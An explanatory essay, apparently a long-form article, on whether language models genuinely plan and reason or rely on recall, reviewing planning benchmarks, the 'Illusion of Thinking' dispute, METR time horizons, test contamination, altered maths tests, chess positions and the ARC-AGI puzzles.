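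Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models used orders of magnitude more energy and time than the classical planners. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically needed only seconds for the tasks they solved, while a model such as DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. The test accepted any valid plan, however long, and classical planners remain far better at finding the shortest one.

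Language models are also neither sound nor complete planners. A sound planner produces only valid plans, and a complete one finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. A validation program can remove a model's invalid plans, but when the model fails to find a plan, the program cannot show that the task is impossible. A complete planner can show this by ruling out every possibility.

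Other tests of recent models give mixed results. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, gave models the 600 scrambled PlanBench problems, which are far smaller. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, solved 82.0%, Claude 4.6 solved 60.5% and GPT-5.2 solved only 6.2%. Since the older GPT-5 solved 152 of the harder scrambled tasks, GPT-5.2's low score may reflect how much it reasoned before answering, which users can adjust. GLM-5 did best on the scrambled blocks problems but solved only 23.2% of a set of problems about delivering packages, so a good planning score in one domain is a poor guide to performance in another.

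### Does one small error ruin a long plan?

LeCun has a more general reason to doubt that language models can plan. In his 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he argued that each token a model writes has some chance of taking the answer off course. If this chance is e for every token and the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

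If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a 1,000-token answer has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being correct. LeCun acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption.

GPT-5's longest valid plan in the study by Corrêa and colleagues had 1,729 steps and was for Miconic, the domain with the lift. If GPT-5 had a 1% chance of getting each step wrong, it would produce a valid plan of that length about once in 35 million attempts. For an even chance of success, its error rate could be no higher than about one in 2,500 steps. Each step consists of several tokens, so the error rate per token would have to be lower still.

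The formula is correct, but the argument fails because it assumes that writing one token at a time fixes e at a value large enough to matter. Moving passengers by lift is repetitive. A model can go to a passenger's floor, let them in, go to their destination and let them out, then repeat this for the next passenger. At four actions each, 1,729 steps would be enough to move 432 passengers. If GPT-5 used a procedure like this, the thousandth step was hardly more difficult than the tenth, as long as it kept track of who was still waiting.

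The argument also assumes that the model cannot correct a mistake. This holds for the final plan, which the validation program rejects if even one step is impossible. But in the reasoning before the plan, a model can correct an error, such as moving a block that has another on top of it, by trying a different move. The length of the whole output is therefore a poor predictor of whether the answer will be right.

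One very long plan does not show that errors never accumulate. Most of the tasks the models failed were large, and an error rate of 1 in 2,500 steps would still ruin most 10,000-step plans. But developers can raise this limit by reducing the error rate, so it is not the permanent barrier LeCun described.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many people took as proof that reasoning models do not reason. The team tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles, made each puzzle gradually harder, and checked every move with a simulator. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves,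 so 3 discs need 7 moves and 10 discs need 1,023.

On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help, even though they then only had to follow it.

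The number of moves the models made before failing also varied widely between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves to solve. The researchers suggested that the model had seen few examples of the larger river crossings in training. Marcus welcomed the paper as further evidence of the weakness he had described since the 1990s, and noted that it also supported Kambhampati's doubts about written reasoning.

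Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Claude and later described as a joke that had got out of hand. But he correctly pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution. Apple's researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve them.

Lawsen also argued that the long Tower of Hanoi solutions would not fit within the models' output limit. At about ten tokens a move, a solution for 15 discs would need more than 300,000 tokens, while the limit was 64,000. The argument holds for 15 discs, but the models' accuracy had already collapsed at around 10 discs, where a solution takes only about 10,000 tokens. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print all the moves for 15 discs, models wrote it correctly. But the program appears in many textbooks, so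 a system that relied on recall would also do well on this task.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only river crossings that have solutions, models solved them easily, even with more than 100 pairs of people. They partly replicated the Tower of Hanoi result. Models still struggled at around eight discs, even when the researchers removed the problem of output length by letting them solve the puzzle a few moves at a time.

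Apple's paper found a weakness in how models carry out long procedures, although the river crossings were not evidence for it. Failing to carry out a procedure is different from failing to plan. A person who knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi would probably also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves without pegs or paper.

A later experiment showed that software around a model can prevent such mistakes. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues had a language model solve the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh copy of the model, told it the strategy and the current position, and accepted an answer only when it had won a vote by a clear margin. No mistakes survived the voting, but the model did no planning, since the researchers supplied the strategy.

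### Kambhampati's view of reasoning models

Kambhampati describes the newest models differently from GPT-4. In their 2025 paper, he and his colleagues accept that reasoning models are clearly better at planning, and call them better generators, meaning that their guesses are more often correct. The researchers leave open whether these models do more than approximate retrieval.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning works by "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". A program checks whether the model's attempts are correct, and training gradually builds the results of those checks into the model's guesses. They expect a model trained on problems of one size to do worse on larger ones, so developers would have to keep repeating the process.

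A later version of the argument is about the reasoning that models write before they answer. Kambhampati and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through mazes, with the steps of a standard search algorithm written out as reasoning. They then trained other models on steps from different mazes, which made no sense for the maze being solved. These models found paths about as often as the first ones, and sometimes more often. A model trained on complicated mazes failed on mazes with no walls, often writing extremely long reasoning when almost none was needed.

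These experiments are a good reason not to treat a model's reasoning as a record of how it found a plan, but they do not show that the reasoning is useless. The three reasoning models that Liu and colleagues interrupted could rarely give the answer to a hard problem until they had written a large part of their reasoning. The tokens may help the model calculate in a way that their ordinary meaning does not reveal. The maze models were also small and specialised, so it is unclear how far the result applies to Gemini or GPT-5.

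The point about reasoning also weakens one piece of evidence for planning. Corrêa and colleagues inferred from Gemini's written reasoning that it had not recognised four of the domains. But according to Kambhampati and colleagues, Google does not show users the model's actual reasoning tokens, so Gemini may have recognised a domain without the visible text showing it.

Even so, the meaning of "retrieval" has changed since 2023, when it explained why models failed if the words in a problem were changed. If the term also covers a model that reads unfamiliar rules made of random strings and writes a valid plan for a new task, it no longer gives a reason to expect models to fail at planning. The remaining disagreement is mostly about reliability, and Kambhampati's case on that point is strong. He has long recommended having a separate program check a model's plans, and he chose verifiers and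 thinking traces as the subject of an invited talk in July 2026.

In an arrangement called LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes a plan, a reliable program checks it for errors, and the model tries again until the plan passes. Valmeekam and colleagues report that in an early test this arrangement reached 82% on a set of Blocksworld problems, when no ordinary model could reach that score alone. Replacing the ordinary model with o1 improved the results further.

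Other researchers leave the search to a classical planner. In one setup in *SokoBench* (2026), the model only translates a Sokoban puzzle into a formal planning language. A program checks whether the translation is well formed and returns the result to the model, and a planner then solves the puzzle. Jiang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights for this approach and solved 87.3% of the scrambled PlanBench problems with it. This beat every larger model they tested without a planner, although the planner did the planning that the test was designed to measure.

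Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, recommend using language models to write a planning program for a whole family of problems. People can then check the program once and run it as often as they like with little computation. This makes sense for a warehouse that solves similar problems every day, but it is less useful for a task that nobody can describe exactly in advance.

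### Long practical tasks

Most practical tasks are of this kind. Someone looking for a fault in a large program cannot list every action and its effects beforehand, so they try something, see what happens and change the plan. METR, a non-profit organisation in California that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure it calls time horizons to assess how well models do on such tasks.

METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and records or estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. It then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the results:

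P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b describes how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the model has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR later corrected its method, which reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

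A horizon of 12 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish them much sooner. METR's tasks are mostly about computers and come with clear instructions and a definite way to score the result, while much of a person's work depends on colleagues, unclear aims and knowledge of the organisation. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can do half of everything that takes people 12 hours.

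The horizon also measures more than planning. A model might succeed because it knows a programming library the human had to look up, or because it can quickly try ten fixes. But a model that could only recall likely text would have trouble with a task that takes a person half a day, because it would have to keep track of what it has done and respond to results it could not have found in any document.

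LeCun's formula works better here than for the lift. The philosopher Toby Ord showed in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that METR's early results roughly fit a constant risk of failure for each minute of human working time. If so, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 4 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 10 minutes. Errors do accumulate, but the risk per minute halves each time the horizon doubles. By METR's January figures, horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024, though later estimates by other organisations are closer to four months.

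METR can no longer measure the strongest models properly. In May 2026, it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks take people that long, so a few successes or failures can change the estimate a lot.

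## How do models do on questions they cannot have seen?

The strongest models of 2026 solve nearly all of a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote to test them, so recall of published answers poorly explains their scores. Accuracy still tends to fall as questions become less like familiar material, and it fell sharply in the models of 2023 and 2024. The scrambled planning tasks changed a problem's words but kept its structure. Researchers have made similar changes to arithmetic, school mathematics and chess, and have tried to measure how much of a good score comes from memory.

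### Why a leaked test proves little

A test is contaminated if its questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. This happens easily, because people post test questions in code repositories, blog posts and teaching material, and developers' crawlers collect those pages. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the questions and can work out a share a of the rest. Its score is

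score = m + (1 − m)a

A model that has memorised 40% of a test's questions and can solve half of the rest scores 70%. So does a model that has memorised none and can solve 70%. On a new test of the same difficulty, the first would score 50% and the second would still score 70%.

There are four common ways round the problem.

| Method | What it rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alter published questions | Recalling the published answer | The new version may be harder, or the model may remember the method |
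| Write new questions | Recalling any earlier copy | The new questions may differ in difficulty, and they leak once someone publishes them |
| Keep the questions private | Training on published copies | Outsiders can't inspect them, and a developer may have access |
| Use questions written after the training data ends | Recalling them from training | Older questions may be very similar, or the model may search the web |

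All four make it unlikely that a model has seen the question, but a new question can still closely resemble old ones. Exam boards write new questions every year, and a pupil who has worked through the past papers will find most of them familiar. Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" covers this case too, since a model could build its answer from similar questions. A test of whether models can handle unfamiliar problems therefore also has to control how much its questions differ from existing ones.

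### Changed rules and rare answers

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested models on familiar tasks with changed rules. One task was addition in base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten. There, 46 + 25 is 72 instead of 71, because 6 + 5 makes one nine with two left over. GPT-4 was almost always right in base 10 and much less accurate in base 9. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses.

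We would expect this from the narrow rules that Nikankin and colleagues found inside language models. A stored table in which 6 + 8 ends in 4 gives the wrong last digit in base 9, where the sum ends in 5. But GPT-4 still did better than guessing, so part of what it had learned carried over.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues kept the rules of a task the same and varied how probable the correct answer was as a piece of text. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding method is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that made a likely sentence and only 13% of those that made an unlikely one. The model seems to have favoured probable text, a tendency that pretraining rewards. A follow-up in 2024 found that OpenAI's o1-preview decoded far more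 messages but still did better on likely ones.

### School mathematics with new numbers

The best-known altered tests are based on GSM8K, a public set of more than 8,000 school mathematics questions that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 new questions of the same style and difficulty, and did not publish it. Some families of models did up to 8% worse on the new questions, which suggests that they had memorised part of the old set. The leading models did about equally well on both sets.

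In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, then filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of the test. Nearly all of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions, though the drop was negligible for some, including GPT-4o. Scores fell more when the numbers were changed than when the names were. The researchers suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

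They also thought it telling that a model's score varied so much between versions. For Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, the best and worst versions were more than 12 percentage points apart. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that chance alone produces such variation. If a model gets every question right with probability 0.9, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of

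√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. The best and worst of 50 such tests would typically be about 13 points apart, although the model's ability never changed. The spread would be smaller if the model always got some questions right, but this is enough to show that a gap of 12 points need not mean anything.

Chance explains the drop in average scores less easily. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the new versions. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side, independently of the others, 21 or more would score higher on the originals about once in 2,200 tries. But the models all answered the same questions, so their results are not independent. If the new versions were slightly harder, they would lower every model's score.

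The altered questions do seem to have been harder. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found that they tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. The researchers retested 20 of the models and allowed for the fact that 50 versions of one question are not independent. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change, and in four of those the effect was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the size of the numbers.

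The causes also differed between models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, so it probably had trouble with calculation. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt listed the known quantities before solving the problem. Długosz and colleagues found only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, whose drops they could not explain except by patterns learned in training. A drop that fails a significance test may still be real, and all these models have fewer than 30 billion weights. Even so, the original result is too weak to support a general conclusion about reasoning.

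In a second experiment, which Długosz and colleagues did not repeat, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but Llama 3 8B and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65% across the models, and even o1-preview's accuracy fell considerably.

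A model might do this because school questions rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so it has learned to use every number. The researchers partly tested this by showing models eight solved examples that each contained an irrelevant detail. The examples did not help Llama 3 8B, and Phi-3 did slightly worse with them. The experiment did not compare the models with people. In a well-known French study from 1979, young pupils were told how many sheep and goats were on a ship and then asked the captain's age. Most of them answered by adding up the animals.

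Asking a newer model about Oliver would prove little now, because the altered question has also leaked. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* prints it in full, as do many web pages.

Models still score lower on newer sets of altered questions. *GSM-SEM* (2026) tested models including GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Llama 4 on GSM8K questions with changed meanings. GPT-4.1 did 2.8% worse than on the originals, and Grok 3 did 1.1% worse, which could be chance. On the altered questions that passed the strictest filter, the drops were 12.2% and 14.0%, respectively. A strict filter may also select harder questions, so these figures are an upper estimate of what memory contributes.

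*Semantic Deception* (2025) reports a single example from a reasoning model, OpenAI's o3. Researchers gave it an addition problem written in symbols with misleading meanings. It worked out that the problem was 34,825 + 6,071 but answered 9,496 instead of 40,896. The researchers tried only a few such problems on o3 and call this example one data point. The planning results are much better evidence, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly as well when random strings replaced every name.

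### How much of a test do models already know?

Some researchers try to detect memorised questions directly. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to physics. For 13.8% of the questions, the results contained both the correct answer and much of the question's wording. The rate for philosophy was 66.7%, but the sample included only nine philosophy questions, six of which met these criteria.

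They then reworded 100 other questions to describe the key people or things indirectly. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Qwen3-235B dropped from 83.3% to 68.8%, while GPT-4o did not drop at all. But an indirect description adds a step to the question, so it may be harder even for someone who has memorised nothing. The size of the average drop is also uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by subject gives 11.5 points instead of 7. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored only 29% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which looks like a fault in the procedure.

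In one test, they hid one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question and asked the model to write it. Knowing the subject helps a person find the right answer but doesn't tell them how the examiner worded a wrong one. On average, the models reproduced the hidden answer word for word 14.2% of the time. Some wrong answers are easy to guess, as when the options are the four combinations of "true" and "false", but this is still good evidence that models have memorised some of the test.

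Reddy and Karmakar's headline figure, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorisation, is much less convincing because it also includes questions in which a model filled in one missing word. Pretraining teaches a model to do that even in text it has never read.

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested coding models in *Learned or Memorized?* by making a series of small changes to the prompts in 19 test sets. Each change was too slight to affect a person's answer. They measured the largest fall in performance from one step to the next, since a sharp fall suggests that a model memorized the problems rather than learned to solve them. StarCoder's performance fell by up to 0.8 on a test called APPS, which fits the theory well because StarCoder's training data included APPS. QwenCoder's largest fall was below 0.4 on most tests.

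All eight models did only slightly worse when prompts were changed on Defects4J and CVEFixes, two tests that many programmers suspected had leaked. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned general skills from the tests. A small fall could have other causes, such as a model doing so badly on the original prompt that it can't do much worse. A large fall is ambiguous too, as the researchers acknowledge, because a model may fail on a changed prompt if it never learned that kind of problem properly.

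### New problems for the strongest models

Tests of school mathematics no longer distinguish between the best models, so researchers have written harder ones. One is FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for the test, with answers that a program can check. When Tier 4 opened in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and corrected the set. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) has 43 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. OpenAI itself reports a score of 98%.

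The corrections cannot explain the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the full set would equal about 9% on the remaining problems.

Access to the problems is a more serious concern. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath and received many of the problems with their solutions, although Epoch kept some back. Epoch says OpenAI agreed not to train on the problems it received, but outsiders cannot verify this. Unsolved problems are a safer test because they have no known answer to leak, and AI systems have solved some of those too.

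The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed its 2,500 questions, in fields from classics to chemistry. GPT-4o scored about 3%. In November 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools.

The organisers accepted only questions that leading models had failed, so the first scores were bound to be low and later progress looks larger than it was. A model that gets a question right three times in ten will usually fail it during selection, but may get it right the next time without having improved. The answers are also less reliable than FrontierMath's. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers. Most of the questions are public, so newer models may have trained on them, and models with web access can look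 them up.

Mathematical olympiads provide new questions on a known date, and graders mark the whole proof. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, gave models the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of its release. Most reasoning models earned less than 5% of the marks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter. Gemini 2.5 Pro was again the best publicly available model when MathArena tested models on the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. It earned 13 of 42 points, and a bronze medal required 19.

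In the same week, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems and earned 35 points, enough for gold. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers, while OpenAI recruited former medallists to grade its own.

Nobody could have published solutions to these problems before the competition. But contestants prepare by practising on decades of old problems, and the organisers choose new ones that can be solved with school-level methods. A model that solves them can therefore find and combine known techniques on new problems, which a system that only recalled whole solutions could not do. Solving them does not show that the model could invent a new technique.

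A gold medal also doesn't mean the same for a model as for a teenager. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes this point in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture she gave in 2025. She quotes a group of AI researchers who warn that expert mathematical reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems do not measure. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) object more generally to treating a model's results on human tests as evidence of human-like traits. Exams for people can assume that candidates haven't memorised a library's worth of text, but that assumption may not hold for a model.

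### Chess positions that no game would produce

Nobody can say how far all these new questions are from the training data, because developers keep most of it secret. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, avoided this problem by using a game whose history is on record. They could therefore set the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar before the test.

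The researchers prepared three groups of 500 chess positions. The well-known positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the nearby positions, the researchers started a normal game, made ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any result found in the database. For the strange positions, they placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random. A model received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move.

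The rules of chess are the same in all three groups, so someone who knows them should be able to find a legal move in any position. The table shows how often the GPT models proposed an illegal one.

| Model | Well-known | Nearby | Strange |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

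Newer models from other companies followed the same pattern at their lowest reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of well-known positions and 51.6% of strange ones. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 2.2% and 72.0%, but a length limit cut off 200 of its 500 answers on the strange positions. Without those answers, the second figure was 54.3%.

The quality of the moves fell as well. The researchers used a strong chess program to measure how much each move worsened the player's position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost an average of 12 centipawns per move in well-known positions and 299 in strange ones, about the value of a knight or bishop. When the GPT models did not reason at length, even their legal moves in strange positions were no better than legal moves picked at random.

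Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models exploit what they have memorised. They base this on the finding that 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced GPT-5's losses by 22.5% in well-known positions but by only 3.8% in strange ones. This argument is weak because GPT-5 wrote five times as many tokens for the strange positions, and any player who thinks longer about harder positions gains less per minute. In total, reasoning cut losses most in nearby positions, which were missing from the database. The reduction there was 85%, compared with 77% in well-known positions and 65% in strange ones.

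A transformer trained only on chess is better than general language models at following the rules. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained one with 270 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The model consistently chose legal moves in positions very unlike those in its training games, and it found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, it adapted its strategy to some extent but was weaker than programs that search ahead. So the transformer design itself is not the cause of general language models' trouble with strange positions.

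### Mitchell's principles, applied to the chess result

Mitchell thinks AI researchers should borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since neither can explain how they solved a problem. She proposes six principles:

- Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in whatever you are testing.
- Doubt every explanation, including your own, and run control experiments for the alternatives.
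- Vary the questions to find out whether the ability is robust.
- Ask how the system produces its answers.
- Separate competence from performance, because a system may have an ability that the test prevents it from showing.
- Study the errors, and publish results that disappoint.

Mitchell's example of a control experiment comes from research on infants. In 2007, psychologists showed babies a puppet that struggled up a hill, helped by one character and pushed down by another. The babies then reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred kind behaviour. In 2012, another team noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the scenes with the helper. When they made it bounce in both kinds of scene, the preference disappeared. The first team disputed this, and a 2024 replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Mitchell says such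 exchanges are rare in AI research, though the dispute over GSM-Symbolic is a good example of one.

She and Martha Lewis varied a test of analogies. In the original test, for example, if "abc" changes to "abd", then "pqrs" should change to "pqrt". They asked the same kind of question using invented alphabets, with some letters in a different order or symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models did much worse. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that GPT-4 could solve such problems when it could run code to count positions in the new alphabet. If they are right, GPT-4 could reason by analogy, but its trouble with counting led to wrong answers.

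The sixth principle changes how to interpret the chess experiment. Pleiss and colleagues examined the illegal moves and traced many of them to check, where an enemy piece attacks the king and the player must make a move that ends the attack. Scattering pieces at random often produces a check, so the player to move was in check in 54% of the strange positions but only 0.4% of the well-known ones. In the strange positions, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning proposed an illegal move 21.9% of the time when in check and 0.9% of the time otherwise.

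So GPT-5 generally moved the pieces correctly, even on boards that no real game would produce. Its failures came almost entirely from missing an attack on its king or responding to it wrongly. This is a real weakness, but much narrower than being unable to apply the rules of chess to unfamiliar positions. Models that reasoned less had a broader problem. Even with checks excluded, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in nearby positions to 51.7% in strange ones.

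Pleiss and colleagues did not have people play the same positions. They cite an experiment in which novices and experts looked for checks in both familiar and unfamiliar notation and made errors less than 1% of the time. That task was simpler than finding a legal move on a crowded board described by a line of text, so it is unclear how often a person would make GPT-5's mistake.

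## What do the ARC-AGI tests show about learning new tasks?

In September 2026, a language model worked out the rules of small, unpublished computer games without instructions, and usually won them in fewer moves than a typical person. Six months earlier, every leading model had scored below 1% on the same test. The games belong to ARC-AGI, a series of tests from François Chollet and the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. In the chess experiment, models had to apply familiar rules to strange positions, but in ARC-AGI they have to find a new rule each time. The results are good evidence that models can learn something new during a test, but they show much less about how far practice on similar puzzles prepared the models for it.

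### Skill and the ability to learn

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing when they compared people and programs at games such as chess. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and can probably learn many other things too. But a program may play well only because its developers gave it a great deal of knowledge or trained it on an enormous number of games, so its skill is poor evidence of what else it could learn.

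He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system gains skill. For a single task, his measure is roughly

intelligence = (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

The full measure averages this over many tasks and gives more weight to valuable ones. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if what the system started with and the simplest behaviour that worked during practice together contain everything needed for the test, and it rises as the test requires more that is new.

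Suppose Ana and Ben learn a new card game. Both start with the same knowledge of cards, worth 10 units of information, and each game they play offers one more unit. Ana plays well after 10 games, and Ben reaches the same standard after 50. The bottom of the fraction is 10 + 10 = 20 for Ana and 10 + 50 = 60 for Ben, so Ana is three times as intelligent by this measure. Someone who only watched them play afterwards would see no difference in skill. A program with the winning strategy built in would need no practice, but its generalisation difficulty would be 0, so its intelligence would also be 0.

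Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defined them by the length of the shortest programs, and no general method can find those. He recommended comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge. His puzzles therefore require only what he thinks people are born with, such as the ideas that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that shapes can be inside or next to each other. He wrote that developers should not use such a test on systems with more knowledge. Language models have more, which weakens any comparison between their scores and people's.

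Chollet offered his definition as useful, not as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence is just efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it.

### Puzzles with coloured grids

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published with his 2019 paper, consists of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of grids, before and after some change. The solver has to find the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. One puzzle in the paper asks for the missing part of a symmetrical pattern. Here is a much smaller puzzle of the same kind, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell.

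| Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | Test, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 | 0 4 0 0 | 0 4 4 0 | 6 0 0 0 |
| 2 3 0 0 | 2 3 3 2 | 5 0 0 0 | 5 0 0 5 | 0 7 0 0 |
| | | | | 8 8 0 0 |

The rule is to make the right half a mirror image of the left. Copying the left half unchanged would turn the first row into 1 0 1 0, which does not match the examples. The answer is 6 0 0 6, then 0 7 7 0, then 8 8 8 8. Remembering which cells changed colour would not be enough, because the test grid has an extra row and different colours.

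Two people who took the private version of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The program that won the first competition in 2020 scored about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but that the best score rose only to about 34%.

Scores rose faster once systems began to adapt during the test. The winning team of 2024 reached 53.5% by training its network further during the test, and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 adapted through their written reasoning. The foundation concludes in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that base models can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, but that reasoning models have some ability to handle new problems. So Chollet's own organisation no longer applies the strongest form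 of the claim to reasoning models. It maintains that they reason well only in fields where they have plenty of knowledge and where developers could check their answers automatically during training.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but made the rules more complicated, so a puzzle takes people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. ARC Prize (2025) reported that language models without extra reasoning scored 0% and that reasoning systems scored less than 10%. The 2024 winners scored 3%, down from 53.5% on the earlier test, according to the technology news site The Decoder. ARC Prize lists a score of 3.0% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 and a best score of 92.5% by July 2026.

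ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, meaning that at least two people solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it. A typical person would not solve every puzzle.

### How far can practice go?

Although ARC Prize keeps its test puzzles private, developers can give a model practice on similar ones. They can have a model invent and solve puzzles in the same style, use a program to pick out the correct solutions, and train the model on the reasoning behind them. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles. ARC Prize believes that leading models had this kind of practice for both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not their developers intended it.

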